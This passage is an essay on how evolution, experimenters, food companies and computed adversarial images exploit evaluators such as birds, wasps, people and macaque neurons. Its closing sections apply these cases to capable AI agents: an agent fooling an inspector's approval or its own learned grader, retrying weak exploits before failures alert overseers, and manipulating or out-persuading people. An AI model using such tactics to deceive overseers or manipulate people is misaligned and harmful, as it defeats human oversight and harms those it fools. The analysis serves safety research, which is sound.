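The objection does not apply to the smallest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues tested, because changes of 2 levels are far too slight to turn a picture of an omelette into a picture of a cat. But those perturbations changed only two choices in a hundred. In none of these experiments did a change too small to turn one object into another have a large effect on what people reported.

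### Guessing what the network sees

People may also agree with networks because they are good at guessing the networks' labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people abstract patterns that a network labels as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. They told participants that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess its label. In other experiments, people did the same for static-like images and altered digits, or simply said what a pattern looked like. Most participants matched the network more often than chance.

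In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found the average agreement much less impressive.

| Task | Share of people who beat chance | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
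| Choose from 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight static-like images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Guess which digit the network saw in an altered digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |

With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random gets one match on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By this measure, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. Nobody in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half or more of the pictures.

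Dujmović and colleagues then made guessing harder. For an orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, because all of these could contain such a curve. Across ten pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance and 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had assigned its label with more than 99% confidence from 1,000 options. People could evidently narrow a pattern down to a group of similar-looking objects, but could rarely tell which of them matched the network's label.

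Guessing therefore accounts for much of the agreement on abstract patterns. It is a weaker explanation for the results of Gaziv and colleagues, because the correct original category was always among the nine options, yet people picked it only about a tenth of the time. But the limited choice could have inflated the 60% success rate at steering people towards a chosen category. Someone who sees vague feathers may pick "bird" from a list of nine animals, but might have picked "leaf" or "kite" if those had been listed. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the perturbations had a real effect in the 2018 experiment, where people saw the images only briefly, but point out that it was small.

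### Where networks and people disagree

Adversarially trained networks still misclassify many pictures that people agree about. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures that two such networks would confidently label differently, for example as a lion and a race car. They adjusted the inputs to an image generator, which kept the results looking like objects rather than noise. They used every possible pairing of four networks and produced 1,008 pictures. Ten people judged each picture by choosing between the two networks' labels.

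On the pictures aimed at it, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks did no better than chance. Two networks that disagree can't both match people, but one of them could still have scored well. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who judged as one of the networks did, that network scored about 86% or more.

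The result does not contradict the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, because their program pushed pictures towards a category without looking for cases where networks disagree. Reznik and colleagues also used networks trained to withstand changes limited at each brightness value, rather than in overall size. Gaziv and colleagues had found that networks trained with the per-value limit steered people less well. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other adversarially trained networks on the same pictures. Those networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

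A confident classification by one network is therefore weak evidence that people will classify the image the same way. Searching for images that mislead several networks at once, as Elsayed and colleagues did, should exclude mistakes that only one network makes, but not mistakes that they all share.

### Driving neurons in monkeys

Researchers can learn more about transfer by recording from the brain. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) implanted electrodes in three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. On the first day, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained network to each monkey's responses and used it to compute perturbations for new photographs. On the second day, they showed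 each monkey the original and altered versions of these new photographs.

In one set of tests, researchers tried to raise activity at one recording site without changing activity at neighbouring sites. Each site picks up several neurons. The table gives the results for three sites and 50 photographs.

| Site | Range over the original photographs, in spikes per second | Average over the altered photographs |
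|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 |

At the first two sites, the average response to the altered photographs exceeded the strongest response to any original. At the third, it came close to the maximum. Most of the changes were hard to see. These maximums come from only 50 photographs, and another natural picture might have produced a stronger response, but the first site's average rose to about 1.7 times its previous maximum.

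In broader tests on groups of about ten sites, the intended change was 2.6 times as large as the unwanted changes. The network had predicted a larger intended change and fewer unwanted ones than the monkeys showed. It also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every photograph, so the program had to compute a new one for each.

The study measured neurons' firing rates, which are V in this case, but not what the monkeys thought they saw, so it doesn't show that the photographs misled them. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity in this area may correspond to much the same perception, which would explain how a barely visible change can affect neurons so strongly. Veerabadran and colleagues describe some evidence on judgements from another project, in which Yuan and colleagues altered pictures using a network fitted to face-selective neurons in macaques. Both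 monkeys and people responded to the altered pictures as predicted, but the changes were obvious.

Adversarial training also seems to matter for controlling neurons. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested how well networks could control neurons as well as predict their responses. A related abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), describes recordings from five macaques and models built on ten networks. According to Reznik and colleagues, a 2026 paper from this project shows that adversarially trained networks control neurons more strongly than ordinary ones. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, note that a network can predict neurons' responses to natural pictures well and still fail to control them, so predictive accuracy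 on such pictures isn't enough to choose a network for a search.

### Searching a model instead of a person

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo computed their perturbations without using any human responses. Their program changed each image in up to 2,000 small steps, and each step adjusted all 150,528 pixel values at once. It could process 100 images in under five minutes on one graphics processor.

An experimenter who searched on people instead would have to measure the effect of each change. To tell a true rate of 52% from one of 50% takes about

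> (1.96 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 2,400 choices

Measuring the effect of each value separately would then take about 360 million choices for a single step if each value shifted people's answers by two percentage points. The actual shifts would be smaller, so even more choices would be needed.

The programs searched for image changes using networks, so the experiments measure only weaknesses that people share with those networks. People may have other weaknesses that networks have not revealed, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo regard their results as a lower limit on how far small changes can alter people's reports. Reznik and colleagues mention that individuals may also have weaknesses of their own, but note that targeting one observer directly is difficult in practice.

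Some researchers search for images by testing them on the brain itself. *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”* (John, 2026) describes an experiment in which neurons' responses guided an image generator in real time. This avoids errors in a model of the brain, but it requires recordings from neurons, which nobody could obtain from an ordinary viewer.

### What a screen allows

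An attacker who uses a screen can come close to an input-space attack on a person, because a program can set every pixel exactly. It can change a pixel by 2 levels, which is less than 1% of the screen's range. To reproduce that change on a wall, a painter would have to control the paint's reflectance almost as precisely at every point, and dust or uneven drying could easily spoil the pattern. The painted pattern would also depend on sun and shadow, whereas a screen produces its own light. A screen can also show a picture for 63 milliseconds and then cover it with masks, while a painted object stays in view long enough for the viewer to look at it carefully.

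An attacker doesn't control where the viewer sits or looks. Elsayed and colleagues used a fixed chair, and the macaques had to keep their eyes on a dot. Veerabadran and colleagues tested people on their own computers, so they optimized the perturbations to survive rotation, shifts and changes in size. The perturbations also affected people outside the laboratory, although the effect was small there too.

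Eye movements are a harder problem for a painter. A person looking around a room takes in a new view several times a second, and each view would need its own perturbation. In one macaque test, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues imitated this by showing sequences of eight views of a scene, each altered separately. The effect on the neurons was about as strong as with single photographs, but the program had all the views in advance. The researchers suggest that augmented-reality glasses could deliver such changes during normal vision. The glasses would have to compute each perturbation before the viewer looked elsewhere, but the program in the experiment typically took 5,000 steps per image.

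All of these experiments showed images on screens, even the one that came closest to testing solid objects. In that experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed 400 people computer-generated views of objects designed to fool a network from many angles, like the turtle that a network classified as a rifle. Participants tried to pick the network's label over a random one and succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because they were asked to guess the network's mistake, their success doesn't show that they made the same mistake themselves.

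## What the six cases share and where they differ

In each of the six cases, an object or image triggers a response that it doesn't warrant. The processes that led to these objects and images have little else in common.

| Case | Who searches | What can vary | Feedback | Trials | Does the evaluator resist? | Strength | What the fooled party loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supernormal stimuli | Experimenters | Size, shape, colour and markings of dummies | Pecks or eggs retrieved | Tens to hundreds | Only by losing interest | Rod drew 9% to 101% more pecks than a card head | A little energy |
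| Brood parasites | Natural selection, and some chicks | Eggs, calls, skin colour | Young raised, or food received | Unknown | Often against eggs, rarely against chicks | One cuckoo chick gets as much food as an average brood | Often the whole brood |
| Deceptive orchids | Natural selection | Scent, shape, colour | Pollen moved and seeds set | Unknown | Individual males learn | A third of wasps landing on a tongue orchid tried to mate | Time, sometimes sperm |
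| Optical illusions | Mostly psychologists | Lines, shades, motion | What viewers see | Rarely recorded | Judgement does, perception doesn't | Müller-Lyer lines seem to differ by about 28% | Usually nothing |
| Engineered foods | Companies | Ingredients and texture | Ratings and sales | 61 recipes and 3,904 tastings for one drink | Fullness, dieting, drugs | About 500 extra calories a day in one trial | Health, for people who overeat |
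| Computed images | Computer programs | Every pixel | A network's output | Up to 2,000 steps per image, none on people | Longer viewing sometimes helps | From 52% (chance 50%) for tiny changes to 60% (chance 11%) for large ones | Nothing so far |

The strengths of the six effects can't be ranked, because pecks, calories and guesses about pictures have no common unit. Each also depends on the comparison the researchers used. For example, the red rod's advantage was measured against a card head rather than a live gull, though Ross-Smith found no significant difference between pecking at a card head and at a real one.

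The cases with recorded trial counts took surprisingly few trials. Hailman separated the most effective bill shapes from the least effective in 45 tests, showing five models to each of nine chicks. Experimenters and food companies need few trials because they choose a handful of features in advance. Natural selection does not choose features in advance, but it has many trials, because every egg laid and every flower opened is one. Only the computer programs adjusted every part of the input, which was practical because they used a network in place of a viewer.

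Evaluators tend to resist most where being fooled does the most harm. Hosts of brood parasites lose the most, and Feeney (2014) reports that they have evolved defences at every stage from nest building to the care of fledglings. Bulbuls are an exception. According to National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”*, they accept the eggs of the Jacobin cuckoo, which are white and twice the size of the bulbuls' own speckled ones. The cuckoos lay in about one bulbul nest in five, so rarity doesn't explain the lack of resistance.

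### Why small steps can be enough

Natural selection is a blind local search that favours a change only if the change helps straight away. Suppose a convincing mimic needs ten changes, each of which turns up in one birth in a thousand. If every change helps by itself, selection can collect them one after another in about 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 births, ignoring the time each takes to spread. If they help only when all ten occur together, the expected wait is 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, births.

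Success therefore depends on whether a partial likeness brings a partial benefit. *The banded colour patterns of sea snakes discourage attack by predatory fishes* notes that researchers rarely have data on how an animal's degree of resemblance affects its survival. Living mimics also show only the likenesses that happened to evolve.

### Printed insects between a fly and a wasp

Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, solved this problem by printing models of the missing insects. They photographed real flies and wasps from 36 angles to build digital models, blended their shape, colour, pattern and size, and 3D-printed the results in colour. They made three series, each ending at the common wasp, with intermediate steps at 25%, 50% and 75%. One series began with a fly that doesn't resemble a wasp, one with a hoverfly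 that roughly resembles one, and one with hoverflies that closely resemble one.

Wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge learned to flip the lids off small dishes. A printed fly on the lid meant there was a mealworm inside, and a printed wasp meant the dish was empty. The birds had no clear preference at first, but after three weeks 88% of the first 15 dishes they opened had flies on the lid. The researchers then added dishes with the other insects printed on the lids, all containing mealworms, and measured protection by how late the birds opened each dish.

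The more an insect resembled the wasp, the later the birds tended to open its dish. The 75% insects were clearly better protected than those at 50% or below. But after about ten days the birds were opening even the closest copies before the wasps, so no imitation in the series gave full protection.

The conditions favoured the birds, which could compare dozens of motionless insects side by side and lost only a moment by opening an empty dish. A real wasp can sting, and when mistakes are more harmful, a predator should avoid even looser mimics. The same reasoning applies to when a host rejects a doubtful egg.

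Taylor and colleagues also tested mantises and spiders on the series that began with the fly that did not look like a wasp. They prodded the animals with a printed wasp to teach them to avoid wasps.

| Predator | Lowest likeness that protected about as well as the wasp |
|---|---|
| Mantises | 50% |
| Crab spiders | About 50% |
| Jumping spiders | 75% |
| Great tits | None of those tested |

These thresholds are rough, because the researchers tested only eight mantises, nine jumping spiders and 50 crab spiders, and each crab spider saw just one insect.

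With mantises, protection rose sharply between 25% and 50% and then levelled off. A fly hunted only by mantises would probably gain little from its first small steps towards resembling a wasp, and almost nothing from improvements beyond the halfway point. With great tits, improvements closer to the wasp increased protection, so a fly hunted by both could benefit from small steps over more of the scale. If every predator attacked anything short of a perfect copy, small steps would add no protection, and a blind search would fail even though a perfect copy would be well protected.

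A search can produce an effective mimic without matching its model equally well in every respect. In another experiment, Taylor and colleagues varied shape, colour, pattern and size separately and showed the variants to 30 newly hatched domestic chicks trained in a similar way. The chicks took a median of 0.86 seconds to peck at a fly's dish and 1.28 seconds to peck at a wasp's. Wasp-like colour delayed them most consistently. Size also had some effect, although the wasp was only 2 mm shorter than the fly. Pattern and shape mattered less.

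Evolution has more ways to produce a successful mimic when there are two species to resemble, because more body forms are close to at least one of them. Resembling both gave no extra benefit when researchers taught tits to avoid two species of wasp. An insect that fell between the two got no more protection than one equally close to only one of them.

### Biases that come before the signal

The search is easier still if the evaluator already responds to something the searcher can make. *Sensory exploitation* is the idea that signals evolve to fit biases their receivers already have. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* describes two possible origins for these biases. Some evolved for another purpose, such as finding food, and others are by-products of an animal's physiology that selection never favoured.

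The European beewolf, a wasp that hunts honeybees, may be a case of the first kind. According to *The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals*, females locate bees by a compound in the bees' alarm scent, and males produce the same compound, perhaps to attract females. This would be sensory exploitation, but not necessarily an exploit, because the female may still gain a suitable mate.

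To show that a bias came before a signal, researchers compare related species. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* explains that a preference shared by species with and without the signal probably existed in their common ancestor. Ross-Smith cites a frog whose females prefer calls with an extra ending that males of a related species produce but their own males never do. The gull chicks she tested pecked more at a model bill with a ring around its red spot. A few related gulls, including the California gull, have a black stripe beside the spot, and the family tree suggests that the stripe evolved after the spot.

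In *Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?* (2026), Tagawa, Watanabe and colleagues argue that exploiting a bias evolves more easily than mimicry because it doesn't require a particular model to imitate. On an island in Taiwan, they studied a sundew, a plant that traps insects on sticky leaves. Many sap-sucking insects find leaves by how strongly light excites their green receptors compared with their blue ones. Yellow produces a higher green-to-blue ratio than ordinary foliage, so it acts as a supernormal leaf.

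The ratio, calculated for an aphid's eyes, averaged 2.90 for the sundew's traps and 2.49 for the grasses and sedges around them. Yellow sticky cards, with a ratio of 3.24, caught more sap-sucking insects and their relatives than yellow-green cards (2.19) or green ones (1.47). Since the catch increased with the ratio, even a slightly yellower leaf might benefit a plant. Colour explains only part of how the plant attracts prey, because the sundews caught proportionally more flies than the yellow cards did, and flies showed no clear preference for any card colour.

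### Unequal stakes

How long an exploit lasts depends partly on which side evolves faster. Dawkins and Krebs argued in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They called this the *life–dinner principle*, because a rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, while a fox that loses one misses only a meal. Selection should therefore do more to improve escape than pursuit.

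At a single nest, the principle favours the host because it may lose a whole brood, while the cuckoo can lose only one egg. But many hosts never meet a cuckoo, and every cuckoo descends from ancestors that fooled a host. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) modelled both effects for predators and prey in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*. They found that an enemy's rarity can easily outweigh the unequal stakes of a single encounter. In their model, predators evolved to succeed in more than half of their attacks when prey greatly outnumbered them.

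A similar calculation works for cuckoos. Let p be the share of nests that receive a cuckoo egg and q the chance that the host accepts it. For simplicity, suppose that accepting the egg costs the host its whole brood and rejecting it costs nothing. The host's average success is then 1 − pq, and the success of a cuckoo egg is proportional to q. The strength of selection on each side is the proportional change in its success for a small change in q:

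> selection on hosts = p ÷ (1 − pq)
>
> selection on cuckoos = 1 ÷ q

Reed warblers in Britain accepted 81% of real cuckoo eggs, and cuckoos parasitised about 6% of their nests. At these rates, selection is about 0.06 on the hosts and 1.23 on the cuckoos, roughly 20 times as strong. At Tian and colleagues' site in China, cuckoos parasitised 16.6% of oriental reed warbler nests, which would reduce the ratio to about 6 if those hosts accepted the same share of cuckoo eggs. Selection would be stronger on the hosts than on the cuckoos only if more than half of all nests lost their brood to a cuckoo.

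Stronger selection doesn't guarantee faster evolution, which also depends on generation time, population size and genetic variation. Prinia eggs, for example, have changed about as fast as the eggs of the cuckoo finches that parasitise prinias. The imbalance is greater for engineered food, since a company can change a recipe far faster than human appetite can evolve. According to Dawkins and Krebs, one side of an arms race may drive the other extinct or reach its own optimum at the other's expense, both may settle at a compromise, or the race may cycle forever.

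### Failed mimics leave no record

Researchers wrote about most of these exploits because they worked. A fly whose new markings fooled no predator probably left few descendants, and psychologists have little reason to publish a drawing that people see accurately. We therefore can't use the known cases to estimate how often such exploits succeed, since 20 known mimics could be the successes from 25 attempts or from 25,000.

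A fair base rate would start with a list of evaluators and possible exploiters, drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. The list would record which exploiters stood to gain, how long each had to search and how many succeeded. None of the available figures meets this standard, but some come closer than others.

Snakes provide the most useful example. Many harmless snakes in the Americas resemble venomous coral snakes, which have red, black and often yellow or white bands. *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes* (Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues, 2016) classified snakes by colour. In the Americas, 151 of roughly 1,250 species other than coral snakes (12%) have colours like a coral snake's. In the rest of the world, only about 1% of species have red and black banding, though the paper's definition there is stricter. The resemblance evolved independently at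 least 19 times in the Americas.

The 12% is not a success rate, because related species can inherit their colours from one ancestor and so are not separate attempts, and nobody knows how many of the other species would have benefited from the resemblance. Snakes have also lost these colours many times, often in regions where coral snakes still live. Adding missing species to the family tree of one group revealed two more origins and three losses, so the counts for other groups may also be too low.

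Insects show hardly any such losses. One proposed reason is that insect mimics die out quickly where their model is absent, before they can evolve a different appearance. If so, a family tree of living species would be missing the failures needed to calculate a base rate.

Counts of deceptive orchids likewise include only survivors. Estimates of the share of orchids that offer no reward range from about a third to the 46% given in *Colors for Resources*. According to *Does Reproductive Success in Orchids Affect the Evolution of Their Number*, deceptive orchids have lower reproductive success than rewarding ones, though they produce more seeds per fruit on average. Their survival therefore doesn't mean that deception works better than offering a reward.

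Experiments are a better source of failures because researchers can record every attempt. In the tests on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and car failed. Cuckoo calls reduced feeding by barn swallows instead of increasing it. *Evaluating Aversion to Eye‐Like Stimuli as a Foraging Deterrent* tested whether eye-like patterns would keep herring gulls away from a box. Of 36 gulls that pecked, 13 chose the box with eye-like circles and 23 the box with squares, a difference that chance could explain. But experimenters usually test stimuli they expect to work, and they may not publish the failures, so their success rates are not representative either.

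People may also have missed some successful exploits. Chemists had to record from insects' antennae to learn which compounds in an orchid's scent attract males, and other signals may be just as hard for people to detect. The known cases are therefore poor evidence of how often a search would succeed against an evaluator chosen in advance.

### Familiar cues and unfamiliar patterns

Some exploits exaggerate or recombine cues that the evaluator meets in nature, while others, such as the noise-like images that a network classifies as cats, look like nothing natural. In the physical cases, almost all the cues are familiar. *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* releases the female wasp's compound in larger amounts, cuckoo chicks call like a brood but faster, and snack makers combine fat with carbohydrate. The giant green dummy egg is unlike any that a gull lays, but it differs from a real egg only in features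 that vary among natural eggs and objects.

The red rod comes closest to being an exception. If chicks take it for a worm, it is still a crude copy of something natural, but its stripes may appeal to them only because of an accident in how their brains are wired. Ross-Smith cites simple neural-network models in which preferences for exaggerated signals arose without serving any purpose.

None of the physical cases involves a pattern unlike anything in nature. Evolved evaluators may have few weaknesses to such patterns, or the searches that produced these cases may have been unable to find them. Natural selection modifies an existing egg or flower, and each intermediate step has to be advantageous. Experimenters and food companies mostly vary features that they already think matter. These searches were unlikely to find such weaknesses, so their absence from the physical cases is weak evidence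 that they don't exist.

The macaque experiments came closer to looking for them, and found that barely visible changes to photographs strongly affected neurons. But the program set pixels directly, so those results don't show that a physical search could find such patterns.

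## What the cases imply for capable agents

Natural selection, experimenters and food companies found physical exploits with limited means. A capable agent, such as an AI system with money, good models of people and the ability to plan, might do better. The argument for expecting this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Blind or slow searches have found physical objects that exploit evolved evaluators.
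2. A capable agent can search faster, try candidates on a model of the evaluator and plan several changes ahead.
3. Physical limits alone will therefore not keep exploits out of its reach.

### Testing the steps

The six cases support the first premise, but only for some evaluators. The known cases over-represent evaluators that were easy to fool, whereas an agent may need to fool one particular person. The known exploits also trigger responses the evaluator already has, such as mating in wasps and chick-feeding in warblers, rather than new ones. This limit offers little protection against an agent that wants approval, because people approve things every day.

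Many of these exploits seldom work. By the estimate of Lund and colleagues, drongos accept only about 6% of African cuckoo eggs. An agent that can keep trying could still use an exploit this weak, unless its failures give it away. If each attempt works with probability q, and each failure has a chance d of alerting someone who stops the agent, its chance of succeeding before then is

> q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × d)

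If each attempt has a 6% chance of success (q), the agent eventually succeeds 56% of the time when one failure in 20 raises the alarm, but only 11% of the time when half of them do.

How much faster than evolution an agent can search depends on what it tests its candidates on. A million mimics in each of 100,000 generations add up to 10¹¹ trials. The program that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used to alter images could take 200,000 steps in about five minutes on one graphics processor, so 1,000 processors could take 10¹¹ steps in about two days. But those steps test images on a neural network, whereas the mimics were tested on real predators. If the agent has to test on people, it loses most of its speed advantage, because a two-week trial of a new diet, for example, still takes two weeks.

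A model is therefore useful only if it is accurate. An intensive search may find the model's mistakes instead of people's, as it did for Reznik and colleagues. An agent can reduce this problem by testing its best candidates on people, correcting the model and searching again. An AI system that talks to millions of people would have plenty of data for this.

Foresight is probably the agent's greatest advantage over natural selection. With it, the agent can make ten changes at once that help only in combination, which selection will almost never do.

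However, the people a capable agent tries to fool also have foresight. Unlike warblers, which cannot study the cuckoos that trick them, people can take measurements, publish warnings, ask other AI systems to check a claim, and change the law, as Britain did with its levy on sugary drinks.

A capable agent should therefore be able to find some exploits that physical limits allow. This doesn't mean it could get any response it wanted from any person. Even when an exploit is physically possible, it might take too many resources, people might detect or resist it, or the agent might have no motive to use it.

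### Screens and text

An agent that communicates through a screen avoids many of the limits that a plant or a painter faces. It can show every viewer a different picture with almost no effort, and it doesn't have to build what the pictures show.

Text also avoids a problem with finely computed patterns, which glare or a change of angle can spoil. A sentence means the same on a phone as on paper. An attacker also has an enormous number of messages to choose from, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, sequences of 50 words, although nearly all of them are gibberish. But readers who ignore small differences in the shape of letters will also ignore a pattern hidden in them, so the attacker has to rely on the words themselves.

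In a conversation, each reply shows the agent how the person is reacting. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a message the AI had written.

In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on the experiment with images altered towards "cat" or "truck", Sohl-Dickstein (2023) warned that AI systems will generate "manipulative superstimuli", meaning video, sound and text produced live and tailored to one person using that person's online history. Sohl-Dickstein offered the altered images as a hint that such precise control of a brain might be possible.

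The images are weak evidence for this, because the smallest changes barely affected people's choices and those choices had no consequences. Engineered food is better evidence. Companies used little more than tasting panels and sales figures to develop products that lead people to overeat without noticing. A system that generates video could get feedback from every viewer every few seconds. But most measured responses to exaggerated features peak and then decline, so more feedback would not necessarily keep strengthening the effect.

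### Whose evaluator the agent exploits

An agent could exploit other people's judgement or its own. If an inspector has to approve the agent's plans, V is the inspector's approval and W is the plan's real worth, and the agent can change V only by showing the inspector something. But many designs for AI agents also include a learned measure that scores each possible plan. Here V is the score, and the agent can raise it just by thinking of a different plan.

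Physical limits therefore protect an agent's own measure much less than they protect the inspector. The agent must be able to carry out the plan, but its measure scores a predicted outcome, which may be wrong. The six cases apply differently to the measure and the inspector.

| Case | Other people's judgement | The agent's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Brood parasites and orchids | Close parallel, because one party gains by fooling another | Weak parallel, because the mimic does not fool itself |
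| Supernormal stimuli | An exaggerated object can beat the real thing | A learned measure can peak outside the familiar range |
| Optical illusions | People can err even when checking would be easy | An agent can know about an error and allow for it |
| Engineered foods | Testing on people finds products they overeat | Close parallel, because people seek out food that scores high on their own taste |
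| Computed images | Small changes have small effects | Trained networks give confident labels to countless meaningless inputs |

Mimicry, the best evidence that evolution can find physical exploits, is thus mainly relevant to the risk to other people. The artificial networks are more informative than any animal about the agent's own measure.

### Agents built to maximize a score

In *grader optimization*, one part of an AI system, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. The actor's only aim is a high score. Suppose the designers want to restore a wetland, so they build a grader that predicts how an ecologist would rate each plan. If a long and confusing proposal would score higher than any plan that would actually restore the wetland, the actor does best by submitting it. A more intelligent grader would make fewer mistakes, but the actor would look for the ones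 that remained.

How much this matters depends on how widely the actor searches. Suppose each plan's score is its real worth plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, error then accounts for half of the highest score. This tendency to overrate the chosen option is called the *optimizer's curse*. Here it is fairly harmless, because a wider search still finds better plans.

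Now suppose that one plan in 100,000 is an exploit, with a score of 50 and a worth of 0.

| Plans considered | Best score among ordinary plans | Real worth of that plan | Chance that the search includes an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | over 99.99% |

Considering 1,000 plans instead of 10 doubles the real value of the result, but an actor that considers a million will almost certainly choose an exploit and achieve nothing. Halving every score would correct the average error for ordinary plans, but the exploit would still rank highest, with a score of 25. To discount it enough, the designers would need to know that such plans exist.

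An agent that cares about the wetland itself would also estimate how good its plans are, but it would have no reason to look for plans that distort the estimate, because a distorted estimate doesn't restore the wetland. People usually plan this way. Someone choosing a holiday compares a few places and doesn't search for the brochure most likely to overwhelm their judgement. On this view, the danger comes from a particular design, and designers can avoid it by giving the agent the right aim instead of trying to build a flawless grader.

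But an agent can end up with an exploit without wanting one. A male wasp looking for a female may well arrive at an orchid if he flies to the strongest source of female scent. Similarly, an agent that cares about wetlands will still pick the exploit if it chooses the highest-scoring of a million plans. After training, it may also meet new conditions in which its measure has faults that nobody had a chance to correct.

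The usual answer is that a sensible agent also decides how to search. It builds on methods that have worked before, and it can distrust a plan that scores far above all the others. In the table's example, it might stop at 1,000 plans or search among kinds of plan that include fewer exploits. This answer seems right but incomplete, and it makes the difference between the two designs partly one of degree. Unlike the pure score-maximizer, an agent with the right aim has a reason to avoid exploits. But its protection weakens as it considers more plans and stranger ones, and its aim does little to protect it if somebody else designs the plans it sees.

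*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes a system's ability to exploit an evaluator from its incentive to do so. The incentive is high when the evaluator's scores are used to train the system, and low when the system learns by imitating people. An evaluator used only to audit the finished system is harder to exploit, because the system can't learn to exploit it by trial and error.

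The essay also gives a reason not to rely on an evaluator's general competence. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, lost 97% of its games against an adversary that researchers had trained to beat it. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An evaluator can therefore be excellent on ordinary inputs and still lose to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

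### Human values in unfamiliar conditions

People's sense of what is good might have similar weaknesses. It developed in a limited range of conditions, as a gull's response to eggs did, and trained systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. People's judgments of what is good may likewise be sensible only in fairly familiar situations.

If human judgment has similar weaknesses, even a well-meaning AI system could do damage. It might invent entertainments that people can't resist, or give them power faster than their moral thinking can adapt. In trying to work out what someone most wants, it might in effect search for whatever that person would most readily endorse, and find a persuasive but wrong argument. A system that set out to manipulate people would also have an advantage over anyone defending them, because it is much easier to measure whether people have been persuaded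 than to tell manipulation from useful information.

The comparison with trained networks has limits, because people can reason explicitly and may notice that a situation is too strange for their intuitions. Such reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those humans evolved in. Intuition and reasoning can also check each other, and a conflict between them is a warning. But sometimes both go wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to a conclusion they already wanted. Cults and conspiracy theories suggest that some people can exploit this weakness in others without AI.

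W is also hard to identify for a value. Anyone can check the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler, but no instrument can show that a person values the wrong thing. One possible standard is what the person would conclude after ample time to think and talk with well-meaning people. Dieters come close to applying it when they side with their considered judgement against their appetite. The six cases can't settle what W is for a value, because in almost all of them someone could measure W independently of the evaluator, by counting chicks or calories or using a light meter.

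### What transfer suggests about mind control

The image experiments also support the more sceptical view that there is very unlikely to be a meaningless symbol that takes control of whoever sees it. If the same pattern fools networks with different designs, and people as well, an accident in the wiring of one mind cannot explain it. The pattern must rely on features that anything good at recognising objects would use, and such features tend to be meaningful. The altered images with the largest effects on people do seem to contain recognisable parts of animals.

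The usual examples of control over people, hypnosis and cults, are consistent with this because neither depends on a precisely computed pattern. A hypnotised person has to understand the instructions and is usually willing to follow them for a while. A cult influences its members for months or years, responds to what they do and controls much of what they see and hear.

Transfer experiments cannot reveal faults unique to one person's brain. The macaque recordings give some reason to take such faults seriously, but finding one in a person would probably require similar recordings, which nobody could get from an unwilling target.

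The sceptical view therefore makes one fear less plausible, but it offers less protection than it may seem to, because meaningful signals can be very effective exploits. A cuckoo chick's rapid call works on a warbler because warblers respond to rapid calling as a sign of hunger. The nearest human equivalent may be an argument that sounds well supported.

### Out-arguing the experts

Researchers have tested whether AI can influence people through ordinary choices and words. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that a trained adversary could steer people's choices. There is much more evidence on persuasion, and it is more recent.

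*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

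| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
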